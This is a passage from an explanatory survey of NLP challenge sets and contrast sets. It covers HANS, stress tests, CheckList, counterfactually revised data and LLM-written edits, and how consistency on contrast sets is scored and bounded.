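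McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI and counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment. BERT was the best of the four, with 84% on MultiNLI's own test. On HANS it scored as follows, in percent:

| Heuristic | Correct answer is entailment | Correct answer is non-entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95 | 16 |
| Subsequence | 99 | 4 |
| Constituent | 98 | 16 |

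The other three models got between 1% and 11% on the non-entailment parts. BERT's answers there followed word overlap closely but not completely. It got every pair with swapped subject and object wrong, but it got 39% right on pairs such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists".

When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, none of them repeated from the test, BERT scored 100% on all six parts, and its MultiNLI accuracy barely changed. Its earlier failures therefore don't show that it was unable to learn the difference. Because the new pairs came from the same templates as the test, the team also tried leaving some templates out of training. BERT handled several of these. But when its extra training included passives only as non-entailments, it scored 0% on passives that were entailments, apparently because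 it had replaced one shortcut with another.

### Swapped words, added clauses and distracting sentences

Three other sets from 2017 and 2018 isolate different failures.

*Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg, 2018) tests whether models lack simple word knowledge. Its test set takes premises from SNLI's training data and forms each hypothesis by replacing one word or short phrase. For example, one hypothesis changes a man holding a saxophone to a man holding an electric guitar. This counts as a contradiction because SNLI treats both sentences as descriptions of the same scene. Crowd workers checked the 8,193 pairs. People found the set easier than SNLI, with an estimated accuracy of 94.1% compared with 87.7%. Three models trained on SNLI scored between 84.7% and 87.9% on its ordinary test set but only between 51.9% and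 65.6% on the new one, drops of 22 to 33 points.

The errors closely matched gaps in the training data. ESIM, one of the three models, got 96.1% of the color swaps right but only 3.3% of the planet swaps, and SNLI captions rarely mention planets. Its accuracy was 40.2% on word pairs that had never been split between the premise and hypothesis of a contradiction in training, and 98.5% on pairs that had been split this way at least 100 times. The total score is less informative than these breakdowns, because 87% of the pairs are contradictions and a program that always answered "contradiction" would have beaten every model. Glockner and colleagues advise against using the set as a main test.

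**Weak reasoning, distraction and noise.** Naik and colleagues began with 100 errors by a strong MultiNLI model, sorted them by likely cause, and generated large "stress tests" for the common causes. Their competence tests require knowledge of antonyms or numbers. The distraction tests add a clause that is always true and so leaves the label alone, and the noise test adds a spelling mistake. The model whose errors they had studied scored as follows on the version with the same genres as the training data, where chance is 33%:

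| Test | Change or example | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MultiNLI | none | 74.2 |
| Antonyms | "I love the Cinderella story" → "I hate the Cinderella story" | 15.1 |
| Numbers | "350 pounds of cement" → "less than 750 pounds of cement" | 21.2 |
| Negation | "and false is not true" after the hypothesis | 39.5 |
| Word overlap | "and true is true" after the hypothesis | 47.2 |
| Length | "and true is true" five times after the premise | 48.2 |
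| Spelling | one misspelled word in the hypothesis | 51.1 |

All six models in the study did badly on antonyms and numbers, mostly because they answered "entailment" when the two sentences shared most of their words. Spelling errors hurt some models more than others, and one model's accuracy fell only from 73.7% to 68.3%.

In their negation test, Naik and colleagues expected the word *not* to push models towards "contradiction". Accuracy fell, but wrong "contradiction" answers didn't become more common. Models instead wrongly answered "neutral" more often, probably because the added clause reduced the overlap between the sentences. A low score on a negation test therefore doesn't prove that negation caused the errors, so researchers also have to check that the model makes the error predicted in step two.

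**Overstability.** The irrelevant sentence about a quarterback in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", described earlier, was made with a method from *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017). A program takes a SQuAD question such as "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" and changes the key words, so that ABC becomes NBC and domestic becomes foreign. It then picks a fake answer of the right type and combines it with the changed question to form the statement "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowd workers fix the grammar, and the sentence goes at the end of the passage.

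The average F1 score of 16 published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Jia and Liang call the weakness overstability, meaning that a model fails to distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares words with it. Part of the drop comes from the procedure, which tests up to five versions of the added sentence on each model and keeps the most damaging. With one version chosen at random, the models averaged 46.6. Human scores fell only from 92.6 to 89.2 on that version of the test, so the added sentences did not confuse people much.

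### CheckList

The sets so far each took a research team to build. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, wanted ordinary developers to be able to write such tests for any language task. Their method, CheckList, is a grid. The rows are capabilities, such as vocabulary, negation, names and changes over time. The columns are three types of test:

- A **minimum functionality test** is a batch of simple labelled examples, like a unit test in software. The template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" yields "I didn't love the food" and many others.
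- An **invariance test** makes a label-preserving edit, such as replacing one city with another in a tweet about an airline. The model fails if its answer changes.
- A **directional expectation test** makes an edit that should push the answer a known way. If someone adds "You are lame" to a tweet, its sentiment score should not go up.

The invariance and directional tests compare a model's answers before and after an edit, so they don't need gold labels. Developers can run them on any text they have. The CheckList software uses a language model to suggest words for the gaps in templates, which saves work.

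Ribeiro and colleagues ran the method on the sentiment services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling in November 2019, and on BERT and RoBERTa models trained on film reviews. The table shows failure rates in percent.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sentiment words ("I despised that aircraft") | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Change a place name | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
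| Add a negative phrase | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| Negated negative ("The food is not poor") | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Past opinion against present one ("I used to hate this airline, although now I like it") | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| Negation at the end ("I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't") | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |

The table shows that these commercial services misread "but it wasn't" almost every time. It doesn't show how often they failed in general, because Ribeiro and colleagues published a selection of tests with high failure rates.

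This was hard to see from the ordinary test, where BERT correctly classified 91.5% of the film-review sentences that contain a negation. A model can presumably ignore the negation in many of those sentences and still classify them correctly, as in the data of Barnes and colleagues.

The researchers also checked whether other people could use the method. The team behind Microsoft's sentiment service spent about five hours with it, thought up about 30 tests and had time to implement about 20. They found many bugs they hadn't known about, even though they already had their own benchmarks for negation and emoji. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the study had no comparison group and the lead researcher also worked at Microsoft.

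In a small but better controlled experiment, 18 people with experience in language processing had two hours to test a BERT model that decides whether two questions on Quora are duplicates. The six who worked unaided wrote 5.8 tests each on average and found 2.2 bugs that they judged worth fixing. The six who got the list of capabilities wrote 10.2 tests and found 5.5 such bugs, and the six who got both the list and the template tools wrote 13.5 and found 6.2. Most of the gain in bugs found therefore came from the list alone. The templates mainly made each test larger, with about 200 examples instead of five to seven.

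### Where these sets stand now

The scores above are out of date. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023), the best fine-tuned models reached 97.9% on the single-word substitutions, 76.8% to 90.6% on the stress tests and 84.1 F1 on the distractor sentences. They reached only about 70% on HANS's subsequence and constituent parts.

HANS has held up best. BERT trained on MultiNLI still fails it, as expected with the same model and data. In *UNMASK* (2026), it scored 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on the three non-entailment parts, although the lexical overlap score varied a lot between training runs. Larger models do better without any special training. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), Min, Yang and Wein prompted GPT-4o, now an old model, with the sentence pairs, and it scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MultiNLI. Size seems to matter,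 since Gemma 3 1B, a very small model from Google, scored about 52% on HANS in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), where chance is 50%.

Gupta and colleagues reran CheckList's tests for duplicate questions and reading comprehension, and accurate models still failed many of them. They did not rerun its sentiment tests.

Machine translation researchers now use this method routinely. WMT, the field's annual competition, draws its main test from ordinary text, and other researchers contribute test suites for particular phenomena, as *TACTICS* (2026) describes. *ACES* applied the method to the automatic metrics that score translations, with challenge sets for 146 language pairs.

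Researchers are still writing new sets for inference and grammar. *MERGE* (2025) automatically makes small word replacements in inference pairs and credits a model with an original pair only if the model also gets enough of the variants right. Both fine-tuned models and large language models generalized poorly on it, so small word changes can still cause errors despite the near-perfect scores on Glockner and colleagues' set.

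*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) introduces CenterBench, 9,720 items about sentences with one clause nested inside another, as in its title. A model may guess who chased whom from what dogs and cats usually do instead of from the grammar. CenterBench therefore pairs sentences that have the same structure but differ in plausibility. A model that works out the grammar should do equally well on both. Models that reason step by step were more accurate than others, but in their written reasoning they still favored the sensible reading or refused implausible answers.

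The strongest models can already solve at least one recent set. *Not What You Meant* (2026) tests whether models can apply a stated convention for the word *not* in logic programs, where "not p" usually means that p can't be proved. Suppose p holds if q can't be proved, and q holds if p can't be proved. "Credulous" reasoning accepts p because one consistent way of settling the two rules makes it true. "Skeptical" reasoning does not, because another way makes it false. Under the "well-founded" convention, p is undefined. A model that always uses one reading of *not* will fail under the others. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100% under every convention. OpenAI's older o4-mini scored 98% to 100% except on undefined cases, where it scored 81%. Smaller open models still struggled.

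### The objection that templates are unnatural and rare

People don't write sentences like "The country's history has been turbulent and true is true," so a critic can fairly ask why it matters that a model gets them wrong.

The critic is right that such cases are rare. Only 261 of MultiNLI's 392,702 training pairs (0.07%) contradict the lexical overlap heuristic. If the test data is similar, a model could get every such pair wrong and lose less than a tenth of a point of held-out accuracy. BERT's 16% accuracy on such pairs in HANS therefore doesn't estimate how often it errs on ordinary text. The overall HANS score also depends on the proportion of entailments its builders chose. BERT averaged about 55% because half of the items are entailments, but it would have averaged about 20% if only a tenth were.

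The people who build challenge sets mostly agree that these sets should supplement ordinary test data, not replace it. Isabelle and colleagues write that a random sample of real text is still necessary to predict performance on new text, and Ribeiro and colleagues offer CheckList as a complement to benchmarks. Challenge sets are meant to diagnose how a model reaches its answers. On ordinary text, word overlap and real inference nearly always lead to the same answer, so only unusual sentences can show which of them a model relies on. Sentences that are rare in one collection may also be common in another. Contracts, for example, contain many clauses that begin with *unless*.

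The more serious worry is that a model might fail on sentences simply because they are unnatural. Human checks help here. Naik and colleagues had people label a sample of their word overlap items, and the labels matched the recorded ones 91% of the time. On HANS, three linguists averaged 97%, but crowd workers only 76%. Some HANS sentences are hard for anyone to read, such as "Before the actors presented the professors advised the manager." Still, confusion alone would not explain BERT's results, because BERT averaged 97% when the answer was entailment and 12% when it was not, while the crowd workers did about equally well in both cases (75% and 77%).

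BERT may answer "entailment" whenever a sentence looks strange. HANS alone can't rule this out, because all of its items have full word overlap. The stress tests make it less likely. Their added clauses are at least as strange but lower the overlap, and the models tested on them answered "neutral" more often. Those were different models, so this evidence is indirect.

A more direct way to rule out artificial templates as the cause of failures is to start from real text and change as little as possible. When Ribeiro and colleagues changed only the place names in real tweets to airlines, Google's sentiment service changed its prediction for about a fifth of them.

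## How contrast sets are built

Starting from one item and changing as little as possible is an old method. Linguists use minimal pairs, pairs of words that differ in one sound and in meaning, to show that a language treats the two sounds as distinct. *Bat* and *pat* show this for *b* and *p* in English.

In 2012 the computer scientist Hector Levesque and two colleagues proposed a similar test for machines, the Winograd schema challenge. It is named after Terry Winograd, who published the first example in 1972: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." The machine has to identify who "they" are. Replacing *feared* with *advocated* changes the answer from the councilmen to the demonstrators. All the other words stay the same, so a program that relies only on them can't get both versions right.

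The changed word can still give the answer away. In Levesque's example of a bad Winograd schema, women stopped taking pills because they were "pregnant" or "carcinogenic". Pills can't be pregnant, so a program can work out what "they" refers to just by matching the adjective to a noun. Models passed 90% accuracy on the original Winograd Schema Challenge in 2019.

### The definition

Gardner and colleagues applied the idea to existing test sets. They start from a test example x, the pivot, whose gold label is y. Let d(x, x′) be a distance between two inputs and ε a small threshold. The local decision boundary around x is then the set

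{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε},

where y′ is the correct label of x′. A contrast set is any sample from this set, usually one in which y′ differs from y.

A decision boundary is normally a surface that separates the labels. Sentences don't form a continuous space, so one can't draw such a surface between them, and Gardner and colleagues represent the boundary with a set of labelled points instead. The labels are the true ones, not a model's predictions. A model passes a set if it labels every member correctly, and its consistency is the share of sets it passes.

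Contrast sets cover only the area around individual test examples, called pivots, because language varies too much for anyone to fill every gap that artifacts leave in a dataset. A few edits to a pivot can fill in the area around it.

Gardner and colleagues' definition does not fix the distance d or how to choose the sample, so they leave both to experts, who write examples that are similar to the pivot but differ in a way that matters. They therefore never assign ε a value, and the size of an edit depends on who makes it. Counting changed words would not work well as a distance. "The film is good" is one word away from both "The film is bad" and "The movie is good", and reversing a long review may take a dozen changes that a reader would still call small.

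### From pivot to contrast set

The procedure has five steps:

1. List the phenomena that the dataset should test. For a parser, these might include prepositional phrases that could attach to more than one word.
2. Sample pivots from the test set.
3. Edit each pivot so that one of the listed phenomena changes the answer.
4. Check the new labels, preferably with a second person.
5. Record the type of each edit, so that scores can later be broken down by type.

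Here is one edit from each of three datasets:

| Dataset | Original | Edited | Change in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | "I was extremely tolerant"; "I felt quite sick by the end" | "I was extremely amused"; "I felt quite happy by the end" | negative → positive |
| DROP | "How many countries…" | "Which countries…" | a number → a list of names |
| English parsing | "They demanded talks with local US commanders" | "They demanded talks with great urgency" | the *with* phrase belongs to *talks* → to *demanded* |

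In the IMDb example, both versions mention "quite high hopes" and a bad newspaper review. A model that relies on either phrase will therefore get one version wrong.

DROP tests reading comprehension that involves counting, sorting and arithmetic. The editors reworded questions and also changed the order of events. In one passage, the Spanish regain Bahia in the spring of 1625 and fight off an attack in the autumn. Moving the attack to 1624 would reverse the answer to "which happened first?"

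Dependency parsing identifies which word each word in a sentence depends on. The editors kept the preposition and changed the noun phrase next to it. A parser that always links *with* to *talks* because the two often occur together will miss the change.

Some edits leave the facts unchanged. In MATRES, a dataset about the order of events, one pivot describes an astronaut who "followed a normal progression once she was picked". An editor moved the "once" clause to the front, which kept the order of events the same. Another edit replaced *once* with *before*, which reversed the order.

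Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets, and several depart from the general procedure. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google, so it has no list of intended phenomena to start from. For the parsing dataset, the original sentences chosen for editing were not a random sample, because the annotator had to search for ambiguous sentences and could alter only a small fraction of them. The chosen sentences were also unusually hard. Before any edit, the parser got 64.7% of their ambiguous prepositional attachments right, compared with 79.0% for prepositions in general.

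Gardner and colleagues also write that a contrast set should not introduce new challenges. Yet 38% of a sample of their DROP edits added reasoning steps to the question. The researchers took these steps from patterns in the training data, and the model did better on these edits than on the other kinds, so the extra steps probably don't explain its low score. Still, an edit that makes a question longer and more complicated is hard to call a small step across a boundary.

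Contrast sets are often small. In five of the ten datasets, including IMDb and the parsing data, each pivot has exactly one edit. BoolQ has the largest sets, with almost five edits per pivot.

### What it costs

Gardner and colleagues report an average editing time of one to three minutes per example for most datasets, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 examples. The table shows the reported working time divided by the number of examples. For most datasets, that time includes checking.

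| Dataset | Task | Edited examples | Hours | Minutes per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | reading with arithmetic | 947 | 16 | 1.0 |
| MC-TACO | common sense about time | 646 | 12 | 1.1 |
| BoolQ | yes-or-no questions | 339 | 16 | 2.8 |
| Quoref | working out whom a pronoun refers to | 700 | 35 | 3.0 |
| PERSPECTRUM | whether an argument supports a claim | 217 | 11 | 3.0 |
| MATRES | order of events | 401 | 25 | 3.7 |
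| ROPES | applying a described cause to a new case | 974 | 65 | 4.0 |
| IMDb | sentiment of film reviews | 588 | 70 | 7.1 |
| English parsing | attachment of prepositional phrases | 150 | 25–38 | 10–15 |

In the tenth dataset, NLVR2, models judge whether a sentence about two photographs is true. Changing the sentence took about 30 seconds, and finding a suitable replacement photo took about two minutes.

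IMDb reviews take a long time to edit because they are long and have to stay coherent. Parsing examples take a long time because the editor has to find a natural-sounding replacement and then redo part of the grammatical annotation. Even so, 70 hours is far less than it takes to build a new dataset.

### No model in the loop, and early release

Gardner and colleagues tell editors not to look at a model's answers while they work, because doing so would bias the set towards that model's weaknesses. Results on hard subsets support this advice, since the model used to select the examples does much worse on them than other models do. Gardner and colleagues do allow editors to try a model on a handful of early edits to see which phenomena are worth the effort. This reintroduces some of the bias, as does the editors' general knowledge of what models get wrong.

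They also recommend releasing contrast sets together with a new dataset, so that the dataset's creators have to decide what would count as success before any model has been trained on the data. This is sensible, but their own work doesn't test it, since they made all ten of their sets for datasets that already existed. They acknowledge that sets made afterwards may reflect existing models, but say such sets are still better than an ordinary test alone.

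They advise against releasing matching contrast sets as training data, since a model could learn new shortcuts from the editors' habits.

Their third recommendation is that the dataset's creators edit the examples themselves, because crowd workers may not understand which phenomena the dataset is about. This recommendation is easier to test, because crowd workers had already edited the same film reviews.

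### The crowd-sourced version

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, wanted better training data as well as a test. They hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to revise each review so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. The revised reviews are known as counterfactually revised data.

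The researchers left out the longest fifth of the reviews and sampled 2,500 of the rest. Two workers revised each one. The researchers then read every revision over four weeks and rejected about 2%, either because the sentiment had not changed or because the text was spam. They accepted neither revision for 60 reviews. For each of the other 2,440, they kept one revision, chosen at random if they had accepted both.

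They also sampled 2,500 pairs from SNLI. Workers rewrote the hypothesis to fit each of the two other labels, and in a separate task did the same with the premise, producing four new pairs from each original. Three other workers checked each new pair, and the researchers settled disagreements. They discarded about 9% of the data.

Workers took roughly five minutes to revise a review and four to revise a sentence. They were paid 65 cents per revision and 15 cents per check, and the study cost $10,778.14 in total.

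Kaushik and colleagues found eight common kinds of edit in the reviews:

| Kind of edit | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a fact into a hope | "is fantastic" | "is supposed to be fantastic" |
| Suggest sarcasm | a "realistic" view, meant sincerely | the same word in scare quotes, plus "who are they kidding?" |
| Insert a modifier | "landscape" | "predictable landscape" |
| Replace a modifier | "highly fascinating" | "highly expected" |
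| Insert a phrase | "hardly any action" | the same, plus "or reason to continue watching past 10 minutes" |
| Weaken with a qualifier | "more and more intriguing" | "only slightly more intriguing" |
| Change the perspective | "not all of the story makes full sense" | "some of the story makes sense" |
| Change the rating | "3 stars out of 10" | "8 stars out of 10" |

Most of these edits require a model to interpret words in context. For example, adding sarcasm or "supposed to be" can reverse a review's verdict while leaving its positive words in place. Changing the rating is a weaker test, because a model can get the verdict from the number.

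What counts as a "small" edit also depends on the editor. Kaushik and colleagues compared the positions that two workers had changed in the same review. On average, only 25.5% of the positions changed by either worker were changed by both. The overlap fell from 41.6% in reviews of up to 50 words to 16.2% in the longest ones. So there is usually no single minimal edit, and any contrast set is one of many possible ones.

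Crowd editing also left detectable traces in the reviews. A BERT model distinguished original reviews from revised ones with 77.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. On the same task with the inference pairs, its accuracy was within about three points of the majority baseline.

On IMDb, the difference between edits by experts and edits by crowd workers seems small. Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022), in *CORE*, tested a DeBERTa model trained on IMDb on both sets. It scored 81.4% on the experts' versions and 83.8% on the crowd's, a gap of about a dozen reviews. But everyone understands sentiment, and few crowd workers can annotate a parse tree, so the same comparison for parsing would probably favour the experts.

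### Why small edits should weaken artifacts

Suppose 100 reviews contain the word "runtime" from the earlier example, and 90 of them are negative. Editors reverse each review's verdict but keep the word, which produces 10 negative and 90 positive reviews. Across the originals and edits, 100 negative and 100 positive reviews contain "runtime", so the word no longer predicts the label.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) built a theory around this kind of reasoning in *Competency Problems*. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature, such as the presence of one word, carries any information about the label. With two labels, this means p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ. They argue that understanding language is such a task. "Amazing" may be common in positive reviews, but a competent reader judges it in context because it can be negated or sarcastic. On this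 view, every correlation between a single word and a label is an artifact.

They then model how a biased writer produces artifacts. The writer draws examples from an unbiased pool. Whenever an example contains "amazing" but is negative, the writer discards it with probability r and draws again. Positive and negative examples with the word were equally common to begin with, and a share 1 − r of the negative ones survives. The share of positives among examples with "amazing" is therefore

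1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

With r = 0 this is one half, and with r = 0.5 it is two thirds. Collecting more data from the same writer doesn't bring it back to one half, and makes a slight bias easier to detect and presumably easier for a model to learn. If 55 of 100 occurrences of a word are positive, that is one standard error above chance and could easily be luck, but the same rate over 10,000 occurrences is ten standard errors above chance.

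By this test, SNLI contains many more artifacts than the striking ones like *nobody* and *cat*. The two words with the strongest statistical link to "neutral" are *for* and *to*, common words with a slight bias.

For edited data, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues use two more quantities. The first, eᵢ, is the probability that an editor adds or removes word i. The other, sᵢ, is the probability that the label changes, given that word i is in the edited text. They prove that if these quantities are independent of each other and of the words in the text, word i is unbiased in the edited data in only three cases:

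- the original data had no bias for that word (r = 0);
- the editor always adds the word where it is missing and removes it where it is present (eᵢ = 1);
- the label changes half the time (sᵢ = ½).

The only workable option is to change the label in about half of the edits. The first case applies only if the data is already unbiased, and the second would require adding every missing word to every text, which is absurd. In the "runtime" example, reversing the sentiment of a random 50 of the 100 reviews leaves, on average, 45 negative reviews untouched and creates 5 new ones, so half are negative.

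This advice doesn't fit the usual contrast set, in which most edits change the label. In IMDb every edit changes the label, and the words in the edited reviews looked about as biased as those in the originals. In BoolQ the label changed 43% of the time for the median word, and almost every word in the edited questions fell within the range expected by chance. Both results agree with the theory.

The reversed bias on IMDb is useful in a test because it exposes the shortcut, but a model trained only on the edits can learn the reversed rule.

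Gardner, Merrill and colleagues concede that human edits can't realistically meet the independence assumptions, and they offer the result as a guideline. An editor replaces "great" because it determines the label, so the choice of word and the change of label are not independent. Edits can also create new artifacts. Dixit and colleagues found that several words in the crowd-revised film reviews were strongly associated with one label.

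### Eisenstein's reply

Eisenstein (2022) argues in *Informativeness and Invariance* that correlations between words and labels should not all be treated alike. Suppose *pizza* and *amazing* both correlate with positive reviews. In the sentence "the pizza was amazing", replacing *pizza* with *movie* doesn't change the sentiment, but replacing *amazing* with *greasy* reverses it. Reviewers who dislike pizza are also much easier to imagine than reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult. A model that relies on *pizza* is therefore likely to fail on new data, much more so than one that relies on *amazing*.

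Eisenstein separates two properties that the 2021 theory runs together. A word is uninformative if it doesn't predict the label by itself. The label is counterfactually invariant to a word if changing that word would not change the label. A small artificial grammar shows that neither property implies the other:

- If reviewers happen to like pizza and dislike sushi, *pizza* predicts the label even though changing it has no effect.
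- If exactly half of the positive sentences are of the form "wasn't disappointing", and exactly half of the negative ones of the form "wasn't great", then neither the negation nor the adjective predicts anything alone. Changing either still reverses the sentiment.

The second case also shows how strict the competency assumption is. People don't negate exactly half of their sentences, so in real language nearly every word will be somewhat informative, even if no one was biased. Eisenstein concludes that we can tell which correlations are dangerous only if we understand the task.

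Two other papers from the same year support this conclusion. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that stronger models will find ever smaller correlations even if every individual word is balanced, and that full balance would also remove common-sense knowledge from the data. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that labels in language tasks usually do depend on features researchers call spurious, such as negation.

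Eisenstein seems right about the definition, but this does little to weaken the case for contrast sets. An editor who reverses a review's sentiment by changing *amazing* and leaving *pizza* alone is applying the kind of knowledge Eisenstein asks for. The "runtime" argument also doesn't require every correlation to be an artifact, as long as editors leave irrelevant words unchanged.

### Letting a model write the edits

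In 2020, Gardner and colleagues thought that programs could paraphrase a pivot but would struggle to change its label, because that usually takes a model that can already do the task. Researchers have since tried to automate label changes with increasingly capable models, mostly to make training data or to explain a classifier's decisions. The resulting edits are suitable for a contrast set only if they are small and really change the label.

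For *Polyjuice* (2021), Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on pairs of similar sentences. A user can choose the type of edit, such as a negation or a deletion, and where in the sentence it goes. Polyjuice does not aim for a particular label, so people still have to label its output, as *AutoCAD* (2022) points out.

CORE, the system of Dixit and colleagues, does aim for a label. For a film review, it works as follows:

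1. A search model, trained on the crowd's revisions, looks through about 8 million sentences from other reviews for similar ones with the opposite sentiment.
2. A program extracts the useful words from these sentences, such as "spectacular" and "definitely".
3. GPT-3 receives the review, those words, four worked examples and the instructions that Kaushik and colleagues gave their workers. It then writes the edited version.

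Dixit and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that 41% of the labels were wrong for film reviews and 40% for inference pairs. The edits were also larger than the crowd's revisions, with an average edit distance of 0.506 compared with 0.156, where 0 means no change. Dixit and colleagues wanted variety in their training data and showed that it helped despite the errors, but a test set with that many wrong labels would be useless.

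Edits made by newer models still need checking. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, had five open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families edit examples with two prompting methods. They asked 90 native English speakers to label 45 edits per dataset for each combination of model and method. Depending on the combination, the label had changed in 42% to 73% of the film-review sentences and 62% to 87% of the news items, which were labelled by topic. For SNLI, it had changed in 100% of the edits for every combination. The SNLI result is hard to believe, since the readers agreed only moderately with one another overall (Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement).

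Wang, Nguyen and colleagues also tried using other models as judges in place of the readers. Even the best judge differed from the readers by 22.78 points on average. On the film sentences, the judges nearly always counted more successes than people did, so an automatic check would have accepted many bad edits.

Some projects check only a small share of their edits. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) used Google's Gemini to rewrite 1,500 SNLI examples to fit each of the two other labels, producing 3,000 edits. The researchers reviewed 10% by hand, judged the quality to be high and kept the rest without reading them.

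*Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) describes iFlip, a system in which a language model edits a text and a BERT classifier labels the result. If BERT doesn't give the target label, the language model gets feedback and revises its edit. The feedback can be BERT's confidence, the words that influenced BERT most, or a written critique. The process stops as soon as BERT gives the target label.

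iFlip changed BERT's answer for 96% to 100% of film reviews across the three language models used as editors. On SNLI, it changed the answer for 54% to 83% of examples when it edited the hypothesis and 44% to 66% when it edited the premise. The edited film reviews stayed fairly close to the originals, with similarity scores of about 0.80 to 0.90, where 1 means the same meaning. News items scored only about 0.46 to 0.54, so many of those edits were closer to rewrites.

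| Edits of film reviews or sentences | Who judged the label | Label changed | Size of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers (Kaushik and colleagues) | the researchers | about 98% | edit distance 0.156 |
| CORE (Dixit and colleagues) | the researchers | 59% | edit distance 0.506 |
| Five open models (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues) | 90 readers | 42–73% | not measured |
| iFlip (Wang, Wang and Feldhus) | a BERT classifier | 96–100% | similarity 0.80–0.90 |

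The iFlip rate isn't comparable to the others because it counts changes in BERT's answer, not in the correct label. Some of the successes may be reviews that a person would still label as before, which makes them adversarial examples. Counting changes in BERT's answer is suitable for explaining BERT, which is one of iFlip's purposes, but a contrast set built this way would be biased because iFlip has a model in the loop. If someone kept only the successful edits and took the target labels as gold, BERT would score 100% on them by construction, which is the opposite of the bias in a hard subset.

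A sensible compromise is to have a model write the edits and people check the labels. At the rates Kaushik and colleagues paid, one revision and three checks cost $1.10, or about $1.21 per usable inference pair after the 9% loss. If a model wrote the pairs and 40% were wrong, as with CORE, three checks on each would cost about 75 cents per usable pair, plus the cost of running the model. If only 10% were wrong, the checks would cost 50 cents per usable pair.

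## Scoring a contrast set: accuracy, consistency and chance

The simplest score for a contrast set is accuracy on the edited examples, excluding the pivots. Subtracting this from accuracy on the original examples gives the drop in accuracy. Gardner and colleagues also report consistency, the share of sets in which the model gets every example right, including the pivot.

Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 pivots correctly, and 70 of the 100 edited versions. Accuracy drops by 10 points. Consistency could be from 50% to 70%, depending on how many of the errors fall in the same pairs.

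Some reading tasks give partial credit, so measuring consistency requires a rule for which answers count as correct. For DROP, Quoref and ROPES, Gardner and colleagues count an answer as correct if its F1 score is above 0.8.

### How high or low consistency can be

A model has to get the pivot right to pass a set, so it can't pass more sets than the number of pivots it gets right. The same is true of every other member, so consistency can't exceed the lowest accuracy on any member of the sets.

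When sets differ in size, this ceiling doesn't apply to accuracy pooled over all the edits. If a model gets all nine edits wrong in one set and gets the only edit in another set right, its accuracy on the edits is 10%, but it may still pass one of the two sets.

For pairs, let a be the accuracy on the pivots, b the accuracy on the edited versions and c the consistency. Consistency is lowest when no pair contains two errors, because then each error spoils a different pair. A share 1 − a of the pairs fails on the pivot and another 1 − b fails on the edit, which leaves a + b − 1. Since a share can't be negative, the bounds are

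max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ c ≤ min(a, b).

If success on the edit were independent of success on the pivot, consistency would be ab, which is 56% in the example above.

Real errors are rarely independent. A long, confusing review is hard to classify both before and after someone edits it, so errors tend to fall in the same pairs and raise consistency above ab. Ignoring the edits has the opposite effect and lowers consistency. The two effects can cancel out, so consistency close to ab doesn't prove that the errors are independent.

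Consistency also falls as sets get bigger. A model that gets each member right 90% of the time, with independent errors, passes 81% of pairs but only 53% of sets of six. This is one reason not to rank datasets by consistency. Adding an edit to a set can lower the score but never raise it, so Gardner and colleagues call consistency an upper bound on how well a model matches the true boundary around a pivot.

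### A model that ignores the edit

If a task has two labels and every edit changes the correct one, a model whose answers don't change with the edits gets exactly one version of each pair right. If its accuracy on the pivots is a, its accuracy on the edited versions is 1 − a, and its consistency is 0. For example, the model that checked only for the word "runtime" had 90% accuracy on the pivots, 10% on the edited versions, and 0% consistency.

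The drop for such a model is 2a − 1, which is large when a is large but zero when a is 50%, as can easily happen. In the parsing set, for example, the edit moves the prepositional phrase from a verb to a noun in half of the 150 pairs and from a noun to a verb in the other half. A parser that always chose the noun would score 50% both before and after the edits, and so would a parser that chose by coin toss. Their consistency would differ, since the coin-tosser would pass about 25% of the pairs and the other parser none.

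If the edits preserve the label, a model should ignore them. An edit-blind model scores a on both versions, and its consistency is also a, the highest value possible at that accuracy. So a consistency score is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the edits changed the label.

### Checking published results against the bounds

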